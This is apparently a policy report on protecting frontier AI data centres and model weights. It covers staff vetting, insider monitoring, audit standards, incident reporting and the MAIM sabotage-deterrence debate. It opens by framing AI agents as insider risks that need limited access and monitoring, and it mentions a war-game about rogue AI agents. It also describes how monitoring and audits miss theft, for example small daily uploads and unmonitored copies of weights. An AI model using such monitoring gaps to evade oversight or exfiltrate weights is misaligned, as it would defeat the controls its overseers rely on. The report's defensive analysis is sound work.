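Many AI agents can now read files, run programs and use company accounts much as employees do, so they also pose an insider risk and need limited access and close monitoring.

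### Need-to-know groups and vetting

Dividing staff into need-to-know groups reduces the number of people who can leak each secret. One team might know how the company prepares its data and another how it adjusts the training run, while only a few people know the whole process. However, researchers may then repeat each other's failed experiments or miss a useful connection. A company can reduce these problems by restricting only the few methods that would save a rival the most money, and lifting the restrictions once competitors have caught up.

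The SL5 Task Force's draft assigns staff to five sensitivity levels based on their access to protected models and critical infrastructure. *Security Architecture Overview* calls this system the closest that private companies can feasibly come to government clearances. The table shows how the requirements increase.

| Requirement | Lowest level | Highest levels |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Basic checks | Verified interviews with the employee and with referees (levels 4 and 5) |
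| Monitoring | Periodic checks | Intensive monitoring of how the employee uses restricted systems |
| Duties | Standard confidentiality agreement | Special rules for people who control sensitive assets, and restrictions after they leave |

Only people at level 5, the highest level, may enter the most secure areas without an escort, and two of them must be present. Every terminal connected to the protected network must be in one of these areas. A researcher who uses the network every day would therefore need either level 5 or a permanent escort. If most research staff need the network, level 5 could become very large, and vetting everyone in it would take a long time.

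Experts told Harris and Harris that background checks for American Top Secret clearance ignore much public and commercial information, and that an investigator may not see a criminal record from another county. Searching more sources would fill some of these gaps, but it would also intrude further on privacy and match more records to the wrong person, so candidates need a way to see and correct the findings.

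### Two-person approval, monitoring and departures

The draft requires two people to approve critical operations on protected models, such as copying weights to a drive. This stops a dishonest administrator from acting alone. It also helps an honest employee who is being threatened, because they can truthfully say that a colleague would have to agree. The requirement does not stop either of them from describing a method to an outsider.

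Monitoring can reveal unusual downloads, visits to restricted rooms or logins from unexpected places. Ding's uploads averaged about six pages a day, so a system that flags only large daily transfers could miss a similar theft. The original indictment alleged that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a Google office while Ding was in China. Comparing badge records with travel and login records can expose such deception.

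Most alarms will still be false. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, two of whom are leaking secrets, and its monitoring system flags 90% of leakers and 1% of everyone else. It will flag about 20 innocent people and two leakers, so fewer than one in ten of those flagged will be leakers. An alarm should therefore prompt a discreet review by people who can consider innocent explanations, and not lead to dismissal by itself.

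Monitoring records could also expose a whistleblower. One former researcher told Harris and Harris that laboratories were trying to crack down on staff they suspected of talking to the government. A company can reduce this danger by barring managers from searching the records directly and by keeping a protected channel for safety complaints. Since January 2026, California law has protected some employees of leading AI developers who report catastrophic risks.

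When employees leave, the company should close their accounts, collect their devices and remind them which information remains secret. Many companies also check recent downloads. Ding finished his uploads about eight months before he resigned, so a check of his last three months would have missed them. For staff with the most sensitive knowledge, the check needs to cover a longer period.

The draft's post-employment restrictions may be hard to enforce in California, which generally bars employers from stopping former staff from joining a competitor. A company could instead pay departing staff through a long notice period while they work on less sensitive projects and their knowledge loses some of its value. This is expensive, but it is fairer than asking people to go without income and gives them less reason to hide their plans.

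### Helping staff under foreign pressure

A foreign state can threaten an employee's relatives or offer the employee money. Intelligence professionals told Harris and Harris that China usually begins with small punishments, such as limiting a relative's health care or career, and can escalate to seizing property, imprisoning relatives and intimidating people in the United States. In a second-hand account, an anonymous former security official described Chinese students at Berkeley who panicked when a power cut stopped them from making a required check-in.

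There is firmer public evidence that such pressure exists. In 2023 a New York jury convicted three men over a campaign to force a former Chinese official living in New Jersey to return to China. The campaign included threats to the official's family. The target was not an AI researcher, so the case does not show how often laboratories face the same problem.

Other states have also recruited employees of American technology companies. The Justice Department's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged* describes charges that Twitter employees gave Saudi officials users' private information. In 2022 a jury convicted one of them, an American citizen, of acting as a Saudi agent. The case has no known connection to the one at OpenAI.

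A company often learns that an employee is being threatened only when the employee reports it, so reporting must not end that person's career. The company can offer employees a confidential contact outside their management chain, a lawyer, and help with visas or moving relatives to safety. It can also move them temporarily to less sensitive work without cutting their pay. If it fires the first person who asks for help, others who are threatened are likely to keep quiet and may give in.

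### The dispute over nationality and ancestry

Harris and Harris argue that security rules must account for China's power over researchers with family or property there. Former defence and intelligence officers told them that China targets its own citizens and also people of Chinese ancestry, including some Americans. Harris and Harris call Chinese researchers invaluable and don't propose excluding everyone in this group. They suggest expanding Limited Access Authorization, a scheme that lets foreign specialists see some classified information.

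An exclusion would affect a large share of the workforce. One anonymous senior researcher estimated that well over half of the researchers at leading American laboratories were born abroad, and that a fairly high share were Chinese citizens. Independent data are consistent with this. MacroPolo, a research group that studied papers from a leading AI conference in 2022, found that 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China, and 37% in the United States. Its figures include university researchers, and the country of a first degree is only a rough guide to birthplace.

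Ancestry is also a poor way to identify leakers, even if China targets people by ancestry. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers, 400 of them of Chinese origin. Five researchers are leaking secrets, and four of those five are of Chinese origin. Excluding everyone of Chinese origin would remove four leakers and 396 innocent researchers, and leave one leaker in place. It would also miss people like the former Twitter employee, who acted for a different state.

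The US China Initiative shows what can happen when enforcement focuses on one country. The Justice Department launched it in 2018 to counter Chinese economic espionage, but many cases concerned academics accused of failing to disclose ties to China. In 2021 *MIT Technology Review* identified 77 cases and more than 150 defendants. Only about a quarter of the cases included charges under the economic espionage law. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted by then, though some cases were still open.

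Prosecutors lost or dropped several prominent cases against academics, and the department ended the initiative in February 2022. The official who ended it said that it had created a harmful perception of bias, but that he had seen no evidence that prejudice drove the prosecutions. Supporters can fairly point to convictions for theft and hacking, but the department could have pursued those cases without the initiative and has continued to bring similar ones.

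The initiative also frightened researchers whom nobody had accused. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023), a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers. People with strong fears may have been more likely to respond, so the true share could be lower. Driving scientists away can strengthen a rival. In the 1950s the United States stripped the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen of his clearance over alleged communist ties and later let him leave for China, where he led the missile programme.

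Excluding people is also legally risky. American law generally forbids employers to choose staff by race or national origin, and limits discrimination by citizenship. There are exceptions for jobs with official security requirements. Export rules complicate this, because sharing some controlled technology with a foreign employee counts as exporting it to that person's country. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle a federal claim that its checks under these rules discriminated against non-citizens. Harris and Harris want an executive order that would let laboratories hire and dismiss people on the basis of new background checks. Such an order might protect a company that follows a genuine security standard, but a standard that failed people for their ancestry alone would face strong legal challenges.

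Thiergart argues that foreign technical staff are too important to replace and that the United States should welcome anyone who wants to help and can pass suitable new checks. A company could ask every candidate for sensitive work about undisclosed employers, serious debts and close relatives whom a foreign state could threaten. Questions about relatives will still affect immigrants more than others. The company can soften this effect by treating a family tie as a reason to offer protection or limit access to particular secrets, and by letting the person appeal.

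## Standards, inspection and the part of governments

Customers, insurers and governments cannot see for themselves whether an AI project has vetted its staff, shielded its rooms and capped its outbound links, so they need an agreed standard and someone independent to check the project against it. In early December 2026 there was no finished standard for AI data centres, and no American agency had the job of inspecting them.

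### The available yardsticks

Commercial data centres commonly hold a SOC 2 report, an ISO 27001 certificate or both. For SOC 2, an accounting firm examines a company's security measures, either on one date (Type 1) or over several months (Type 2). ISO 27001, an international standard for managing security, requires a company to identify its risks, choose suitable protections and keep reviewing them. Under both, the company decides which of its systems the audit covers. Many sites also have an Uptime Institute Tier rating, which measures how well power and cooling keep working during breakdowns and maintenance, but not during attacks.

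US government baselines are more demanding. They draw on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. FedRAMP, the approval scheme for cloud services that federal agencies use, requires about 400 of these controls at its High level. Cloud companies that handle secret defence information must meet Impact Level 6 (IL6), which combines FedRAMP High with rules for classified systems, according to the *SL5 Control Catalog*. These baselines are mandatory only for companies that want to do business with the government.

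The SL5 Task Force's draft contains 43 controls, but a project would need many more to reach SL5. The draft is an overlay, a set of additions and changes to an existing baseline. Thiergart and colleagues have yet to map IL6 onto it. Under the draft, a company's own security chief or site security manager approves its secure rooms, so the company would be assessing its own compliance unless a customer or government sent inspectors.

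NIST's draft from July 2026 covers only the computing environment. Guo and Tomlinson leave the site perimeter, buildings, operational technology, supply chain and staff to a separate initiative. They analyse threats and make basic recommendations, but do not yet set requirements that a site could pass or fail. NIST is also planning five overlays for AI systems, including one for AI developers. In October, its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, offered only an annotated outline of the overlay on predictive AI.

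| Yardstick | Scope | Force | Main gap for an AI project |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 and ISO 27001 | Systems the company selects | Voluntary, though customers often insist | Does not set a level of attacker to withstand |
| Uptime Institute tiers | Power and cooling | Voluntary | Ignores theft and sabotage |
| FedRAMP High and IL6 | Cloud services for government | Condition of government work | Not written for training runs or model weights |
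| SL5 draft, version 0.1 | Network, buildings, machines, staff and suppliers | Voluntary | Incomplete, and the company approves itself |
| NIST's draft | Computing environment | Voluntary | No buildings, operational technology, supply chain or staff |

### What existing standards miss

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares widely used standards with the needs of a site that one company owns and uses only to train leading models. It finds that many of their controls apply to such a site, but none of the standards was designed for training.

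Ordinary standards focus on data entering and leaving a site, where equipment can inspect it. But most of the data in a training run moves between accelerators, on links that have no inspection points and are too fast for normal monitoring tools. The standards also give too little attention to the management network, where one compromised controller can lead to many others, and to checkpoints, which are used for recovery but are also portable copies of the model.

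Few companies sell the machines, so buyers have little influence over the firmware in them. Outside classified work, few data centre standards require protection against stray radio signals. Responding to an alarm is also harder than in an ordinary office, because stopping a run to investigate wastes computing time. At the $2 billion site in the earlier example, each idle day costs about $1.1 million, so managers may be tempted to let a suspicious run continue.

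Companies have to either treat an AI site as an ordinary data centre or invent their own controls, which makes sites hard to compare. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting from NIST's high baseline and adding an overlay for AI, much as the SL5 Task Force has done. It also wants shared definitions of incidents such as weight theft and checkpoint tampering. Without shared definitions, two companies could report the same event differently, or one might not report it at all.

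### Four kinds of proof

In a document audit, inspectors read policies, interview staff and check a sample of records, for example to see whether managers closed the accounts of people who left. Such an audit is good at finding missing procedures and neglected duties, but it reveals little about whether a skilled attacker could get around the procedures in place.

In a penetration test, hired specialists try to break into an organisation's computers, within agreed limits. The best tests imitate a particular attacker and use current intelligence about its methods. The EU already requires many large financial companies to undergo such a test at least every three years. A similar rule for AI projects would need extra safeguards, because the testers might gain access to real model weights.

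Physical exercises test guards, doors, alarms and staff. The team that Harris and Harris took to an AI data centre assessed its defences but did not stage a mock attack. The regulator of American nuclear power stations stages a simulated assault on each plant about every three years. An AI site could hire former state operators to do the same, with the local police informed and a way to stop the exercise at once.

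Continuous measurement checks a site every day instead of once a year. Machines can automatically report their firmware versions, how long known flaws have gone unrepaired and how much data has crossed each outbound link. FedRAMP began moving from written evidence towards automated checks in 2025. An outsider still has to trust the sensors, and a company could send accurate data from the monitored machines while keeping a copy of the model weights on an unmonitored one.

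### What a pass does and does not show

Even if every attack in a small test fails, similar attacks could still succeed fairly often. After ten independent attempts have all failed, a success rate as high as 26% is still plausible, meaning that at that rate all ten would fail 5% of the time. Lowering this limit to 3% takes about 100 independent attempts, all of them failures.

Real attackers may also put in far more labour than the testers. Five people working for four weeks put in about 0.4 person-years. RAND's OC4 attackers have 100 people for a year, roughly 260 times as much, and an OC5 operation lasting three years would have almost 8,000 times as much. The company can partly make up for this by giving testers design documents and ordinary staff accounts, so that they don't spend their time gaining initial access. Even then, passing the test is decent evidence that the company can withstand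 criminals, but only weak evidence that it can withstand a leading state.

A certificate can mislead even when the auditors are honest. The American retailer Target passed an audit of its card security in September 2013, and within about three months thieves had stolen 40 million card numbers. A company can also certify the service its customers use while leaving its research network outside the audit. Anthropic and OpenAI both advertise SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates, but these don't show which RAND security level the companies meet in protecting their unreleased models.

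Some organisations prepare to pass security tests rather than to stop real attacks. In 2003 guards at Y-12, an American nuclear weapons plant, did unusually well in a mock attack. The Energy Department's inspector general later found that two of them had seen computer simulations of the attack scenarios beforehand.

An outsider judging a security inspection should ask which systems the inspectors examined, what kind of attacker they imitated, who chose and paid them, what they found, and what has changed since. A report that lists several serious flaws, all repaired and retested, is often more reassuring than a short one that lists none. Publishing every detail would help attackers, so a company could show the full report to a government or insurer and publish only the scope, the date and the number of unresolved problems.

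### What only a state can supply

A company mainly sees the attacks on its own systems, while intelligence agencies can watch the attackers. Much of what the agencies learn is secret, so either someone at the company needs a security clearance or the agencies have to prepare a version they can share.

American companies can't issue security clearances themselves and normally need a classified contract before their staff can apply. The American Security Project points out that no general federal rule requires even a background check for people who work in AI data centres. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the government could help with vetting through classified contracts, information sharing or new legal powers.

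Only a state can carry out full counter-intelligence. A company can review an employee's downloads, but it can't tap a foreign intelligence officer's phone, search a home or make an arrest. Governments can also provide air defence, impose sanctions on a thief's business partners and require manufacturers to fill urgent orders first, which could shorten the wait for a replacement transformer.

Government help doesn't guarantee secrecy. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people, including many who had applied for security clearances. IAPS, which wants more government involvement, accepts that foreign attackers often breach even high-security government systems. If a project gives an agency its site plans and staff files, the agency's copies need protecting too.

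### Critical-infrastructure status in the United States

American law defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that their loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy or public health. The government recognises 16 sectors, including energy, communications and information technology. AI is not a sector of its own, though parts of the AI industry fall within existing ones.

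Supporters of a new sector disagree about what it should contain. The American Security Project proposes AI data centres, while Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone*, published in August 2026, would also include model developers, chip design and manufacturing, and the platforms that deliver AI services. It applies four tests from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency:

- The sector's parts must serve common functions.
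- Disruption must be severely damaging.
- Existing rules must leave a gap.
- The sector must benefit from closer coordination.

The case that disruption would cause severe damage is growing. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that essential services are adopting AI faster than they can protect themselves against its risks. It is harder to judge whether existing rules leave a gap. Supporters of a separate sector for space systems have failed to win one, and even they admitted that federal rules already covered parts of the industry. Opponents could say the same of data centres, which already fall under several sectors. The American Security Project argues that this overlap is the problem, because no single agency leads the response to an attack on a data centre.

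Johnson (2026) explains in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that designation would give companies access to federal services and tools. Designation would not by itself make them secure. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* describes a system of voluntary partnerships, and Americans for Responsible Innovation separately asks Congress to grant the power to set minimum standards. A president could therefore create the sector without being able to make a careless company improve its security.

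*CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* (GovCIO Media) reports that CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said the agency was shifting its focus from broad sectors to "crown jewels", the particular systems whose loss would do the most harm. That approach suits AI, since a few dozen sites hold much of the computing power. CISA also has to rebuild its workforce. In September it was about to fill hundreds of critical vacancies, according to Geller's *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (2026).

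The main civil-liberties objection is that the new status could help companies and police watch AI's critics. Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, cites unnamed sources who believe this would be its main effect. Their prediction is hard to check, but companies and police could plausibly share reports about protesters, because some opponents have attacked sites with explosives, although many more have only campaigned against them. A law could limit the information shared to technical evidence and specific threats of violence.

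### Incident reporting

In November 2026, only federal civilian agencies had to report cyber incidents to CISA, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Other organisations could report voluntarily. A 2022 law, CIRCIA, will require many companies in the critical sectors to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the detailed rule, which went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still under review on 10 November.

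The final text of the DHS rule on reporting cyber incidents was not public when the law firm Wiley Rein wrote *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* in October, so it was unclear which AI companies the rule would cover. IAPS wants it to cover the relevant AI data centres. California already requires large AI developers to report some incidents to the state, but the theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so a quiet theft by a foreign state would probably not have to be reported.

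IAPS cites a significant 2023 breach at OpenAI as an example of the weakness of voluntary reporting. The company did not notify the authorities because it judged that the attacker was acting alone, with no link to a foreign government. It may have been right, but a company is badly placed to tell, since states often work through criminals.

Companies object mainly to duplicate reporting. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, found that 80 of 117 federal cyber reporting rules overlapped with others, according to CyberScoop's *CIRCIA* page. In September the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said the government had given "a lot of attention" to fitting CIRCIA in with existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026). A single form that every agency accepts would address much of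 the companies' objection.

Legal protection for companies that voluntarily share information about threats is also uncertain. A 2015 law protects them from some lawsuits, but it lapsed in September 2025, and Congress has since revived it only for short periods. The latest extension was due to end on 11 December 2026, according to a headline in the CyberEyeQ Newsletter.

Reporting within 72 hours may come too late to help the first company attacked, because a thief who heavily compressed the weights could finish copying them in under two days, even over a slow link. The reports would help other companies more, since they could look for the same intruder in their own systems.

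### Britain, the European Union and China

Britain made data centres critical national infrastructure in September 2024, which gave operators closer contact with security agencies and emergency planners but imposed no new security standard. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, proposed legal duties for most data centres of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself.

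The EU comes closest to regulating the security of AI projects directly. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately. The Act does not specify a RAND level, so much depends on how officials interpret "adequate". A separate law, NIS2, covers companies that provide data centre services to others, but not data centres that a company runs only for its own use.

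China grades computer systems from 1 to 5 and requires regular assessments at the higher grades. Operators of critical systems face the strictest duties, though the government does not publish a full list of them. China also has the shortest reporting deadlines.

| Place | Status of AI data centres | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No sector of their own | 72 hours once CIRCIA's rule takes effect, for the companies it covers |
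| Britain | Critical national infrastructure since 2024 | First notice in 24 hours and a fuller one in 72, under the bill as introduced |
| European Union | Essential or important services under NIS2, if they serve others | Warning in 24 hours and a fuller notice in 72 |
| China | Critical if officials designate the operator | 1 hour for critical operators, 4 hours for most others |

A short deadline may produce reports before anyone understands what happened. The government that receives the reports may also use them for espionage. Since 2021 China has required technology suppliers to tell the government about newly found software flaws within 48 hours, and Microsoft has suggested that state hackers may benefit. Any government that collects such reports needs to keep the people who help victims separate from those who conduct espionage.

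### Rules, purchasing, subsidy or voluntary practice

Binding rules would make companies guard against harm to others as well as to themselves, and would keep careless rivals from gaining an advantage. But nobody yet has a complete, tested set of requirements to put into law. Making the SL5 draft compulsory today would require accelerators that may not exist in time. IAPS proposes a phased standard that begins with current good practice and later requires protection against attacks by states. IAPS would also make the standard a condition of some chip exports, which would extend it to sites abroad.

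Governments can get similar results sooner through purchasing. NIST's catalogue is voluntary for private companies but mandatory for government contractors, and Wiley Rein expects that the new data centre guidance could become mandatory for them too (*A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, 2026). Upcoming rules would require contractors handling sensitive data to report breaches within 72 hours (Starks, *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish*, 2026).

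This influence has limits. Americans for Responsible Innovation puts AI-related federal contracts at $675 million in the year to August 2023. The total has probably grown since, but a company would not spend tens of billions on SL5 sites to win contracts of that size. A company can also build one secure site for government customers and leave its research network unchanged.

Subsidies suit measures that are worth more to society than to the company. In the earlier example, a protective measure was worth $300 million to the company and $1.5 billion to society. If it cost $800 million, the company would not buy it, but a $500 million grant could change that decision and still leave society better off. Many taxpayers would object to giving that money to some of the world's richest companies, and officials would struggle to tell which measures the companies would have bought anyway. Grants for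 shared research, such as work on accelerators that resist physical attack, avoid part of this problem because every project could use the results.

Voluntary standards can change as fast as the technology, and the people who run the systems help write them. The SL5 Task Force has brought rival laboratories together on a voluntary basis, without waiting for Congress. But a company can drop a promise when keeping it becomes expensive, as Anthropic did with its SL4 promise.

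The four approaches suit different levels of security. Governments could require incident reports and independent inspection now, since both cost little compared with a data centre and would provide evidence that standards lack. A binding minimum near SL3 would be reasonable, because the leading companies are thought to be close to it already. For SL5, public research money and voluntary trials make more sense until someone has built a working site and let outsiders attack it.

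## Whether hardening AI sites makes conflict less likely

Better protection at an AI site may persuade a rival state that an attack would fail. It may also convince the rival that the owner is preparing something nobody could stop, and that it would be better to attack before the defences are finished. Analysts disagree about which effect is stronger.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that great powers would threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

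Their argument starts from the claim that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all others, perhaps even those with nuclear weapons. Rivals could not trust a promise to use that power peacefully, and they would be in danger if the state lost control of its AI. They would therefore rather disable the project than wait. If each side expects this, neither gains much by racing, and both may settle for slower development that they can monitor in each other. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) names fully automated AI research as the clearest activity to deter, because it could quickly turn a small lead into an overwhelming one.

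The response would start mild and escalate in steps, giving the other side a chance to back down. States would begin by spying on a project to learn how advanced it was. If it alarmed them, they could covertly disrupt its training runs, then move to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on its sites. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that the last steps threaten a country's assets beyond AI.

Under MAIM, states threaten to disable a project before it succeeds, whereas under nuclear deterrence they threaten to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to hold back Iran's nuclear programme. They hope MAIM would work for some years, until states can verify agreements with each other.

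The proposal implies that builders should put data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war. It also implies that states should let rivals see enough to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one, and should avoid hardening sites in ways that look like a drastic escalation.

### How protection could provoke an early attack

Suppose a rival thinks a project has a 20% chance of becoming a mortal threat, and counts that outcome as a loss of 100. An attack would bring the rival a loss of 15, mainly through retaliation. The attack would have an 80% chance of ending the threat while the site is exposed, but only a 10% chance once the site is hardened.

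| Situation | Expected loss from attacking now | Expected loss from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| The site will stay exposed | 15 + 20% × 20% × 100 = 19 | 20% × (15 + 20% × 100) = 7 |
| The site is exposed but will soon be hardened | 19 | 20% × 100 = 20 |
| The site is already hardened | 15 + 20% × 90% × 100 = 33 | 20 |

If the site will stay exposed, the rival does best to wait and attack only if the threat becomes real. Once hardening begins, the rival may never have another good chance, so attacking at once becomes slightly better than waiting. After the work is finished, an attack is a poor choice again. The numbers are invented, but based on them, the construction period seems the most dangerous time. If the rival's loss from retaliation were 20 instead of 15, its loss from attacking early would be 24, and it would wait in all three cases.

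Hendrycks and Khoja accept that hardening can be dangerous. They warn that an opaque, heavily hardened race would risk causing panic, and that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer war if it could no longer disrupt or steal its rivals' models. They also doubt that full hardening is practical soon. The largest data centres give off too much heat to be built underground easily, and the effort would slow the owner's research.

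The original proposal covers the protection of weights in a separate policy against proliferation, under which states would keep weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors. A site could therefore be well protected against theft by criminals and still be open to disruption by a great power. Theft and disruption are harder to separate when the thief is a state. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a defender of the proposal counts stealing weights as a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two countries.

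Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that people who want mutual vulnerability should not pursue security level 5 (SL5), because rivals need to be able to see into each other's projects and to use cyberattacks instead of missiles. People who would rather the United States raced ahead should, in Delaney's view, harden data centres, learn to train models across many sites and threaten severe retaliation.

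Deliberately stopping short of SL5 has a serious drawback, because a weakness left open to one rival is also open to every other capable state. A state that steals a model may also lose it to someone else.

### Thresholds, hidden computing and recovery

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a state could say which step in AI's gradual improvement justifies an attack, whereas a nuclear launch is easier to recognise. MIRI adds that the proposal is circular, because states would use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections but would need those inspections to tell when to carry out the threat.

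Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a deterrent can work without a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. Their comparison with cyberattacks is imperfect, because everyone would notice a national blackout, while a company can automate research without outsiders seeing it.

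Spies could misread what a rival is doing. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) gives the example of American officials who see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a bid for superintelligence. Spies could also miss a real advance that needs few chips. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025. Spying to check on a rival also looks much like spying to steal from it, so the checking itself could raise tensions.

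Even a state that was sure an AI project was dangerous might be unable to stop it. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a project could move underground or spread its training over many sites. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that leading projects still need billions of dollars of hardware in very large buildings, and that states could block the supply of new chips for months or years. Epoch AI's finding that 86 sites held about 44% of the world's AI computing power partly supports both sides. An attacker could reach a large share of that power without finding thousands of sites, but closing one or two would leave most of it intact.

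MIRI expects that sabotage would only delay a project, because engineers can go back to a saved copy of the model. Even Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI's author had seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects without stopping them. The author acknowledges that this is a small sample.

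Hendrycks and Khoja say the threat can be useful even if it doesn't stop a project, because a racing state would have to spend money on defence instead of research, and might avoid the riskiest methods. How much a delay matters depends on the size of the lead. Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States when they wrote. A six-month shutdown could erase a lead of that size, but only if it affected most of the leader's best sites and left the follower's alone.

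Escalation is the most serious objection. The United States said in its 2018 nuclear policy review that it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging non-nuclear attack. China might therefore decide that American dominance was a smaller risk than nuclear war. Mazarr fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which both sides watch for an event that neither can define. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the race itself creates these dangers, and that agreed steps and regular talks would reduce them. This is a fair answer for the talks but less convincing for the threats, since a state must prepare real attacks to make its threats believable.

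Delaney put rough probabilities on the argument, using China as the state that attacks:

- China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless: 70%.
- If so, it carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months: 60%.
- If both happen, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war: 60%.

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6). The figures are one analyst's judgement, but they show that someone can think each step is more likely than not and still doubt the argument as a whole. They also imply about a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4).

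### Defence and traceable attacks

Mazarr draws the opposite lesson from the Cold War, arguing that nuclear peace held because neither side could win by striking first, and that AI projects should therefore be hard to disable too. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States to disperse, hide and harden its own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience and put avoiding a strategic disaster ahead of winning the race.

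Mazarr's plan relies on AI advancing gradually and unevenly, so that no state faces a sudden, complete defeat. If one project could pull far ahead within months, a promise not to attack would be much harder to keep. Hiding sites makes it harder for a rival to confirm that progress is gradual.

Mueller, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), notes that a state can't both make its sites as safe as possible and reassure a rival by leaving them vulnerable. But most measures that protect a data centre can't hurt anyone else. A spare transformer or a second site gives its owner little power to attack, so a rival has less reason to fear it than a new missile. Mueller also warns that defence alone may not deter a rival that would lose almost nothing if its attack failed, because it may try even when success is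 unlikely.

This is why attribution, establishing who carried out an attack, matters. Mueller calls it "unequivocally desirable". Harris and Harris likewise want attacks on AI sites to be traceable, so that the states behind them can expect consequences. Basic hardening makes attribution easier. If only a well-equipped state could close a site, rather than anyone with $20,000, investigators would have just a handful of suspects.

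Hendrycks and Khoja say their scheme does not need attribution, because the risk of losing a project deters a state whoever is responsible. They are right about that risk, but they also want early sabotage to warn a state that it has crossed a line. The warning fails if the state doesn't know who sent it, and the state might blame the wrong country or mistake the sabotage for an ordinary hardware fault.

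Reliable attribution can be slow. Investigators of the December 2025 attacks on Polish energy sites, for example, named different hacking groups. The attacker may also not be a state. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that attribution emerged as a key need when people playing senior American officials were asked to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

A state that knows who attacked it must still decide how to respond. An attacker that is losing the AI race might accept losing its own AI sites to destroy its rival's better ones, so threatening to retaliate against the attacker's sites would not deter it. Mueller concludes that the threat would have to cover something the attacker values more, which makes the threat stronger but also increases the danger of a wider war.

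### Inspection as an alternative

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* treats the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting selfishly, although both would gain from cooperating. In the simplest version of the game, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the two sides end up sabotaging each other.

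Suppose each side scores 3 if both hold back and 2 if both commit sabotage. If only one does, it scores 4 and its victim 1. Sabotage then pays more whatever the other side does. But if the victim has a probability q of tracing the attack and answering in kind, which leaves both with 2, a lone saboteur can expect

4 × (1 − q) + 2 × q = 4 − 2q

This is less than 3 when q is above 50%. Better tracing could therefore make restraint worthwhile, but only if each side expects the other to hold back too. RAND found that adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the chance to strike first made competition more intense.

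An inspection agreement would directly reduce the motive for sabotage by showing each side that the other was not about to pull ahead. Scher and Thiergart describe how such an agreement might limit large training runs. Inspectors would first locate the accelerators, then check records of what each had been used for. They could test the records by repeating some of the work in a data centre that both sides trust. The owner would have to show that too little computing time was left over for a forbidden run.

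A site with 100,000 accelerators can provide 876 million accelerator-hours a year. If a forbidden run needed 50 million, inspectors would have to account for more than 94% of the site's hours to rule it out. If better methods halved the hours needed for the run, inspectors would have to account for more than 97%. Scher and Thiergart add that a cheater could split a run among many small sites, so even sites with about 5,000 chips might need monitoring. Most of these techniques, apart from counting chips, need years of development.

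Inspectors might also learn secrets. In another chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection, Vaynman and Volpe argue that nuclear inspections worked partly because a nuclear power plant reveals little about a country's other forces. The same AI model can serve a business or an army, so a thorough inspection could expose both commercial and military secrets. They propose instead that leading states and companies agree to make military AI systems visibly different from civilian ones. That could make military uses easier to monitor, but it would not show whether a civilian laboratory was close to superintelligence.

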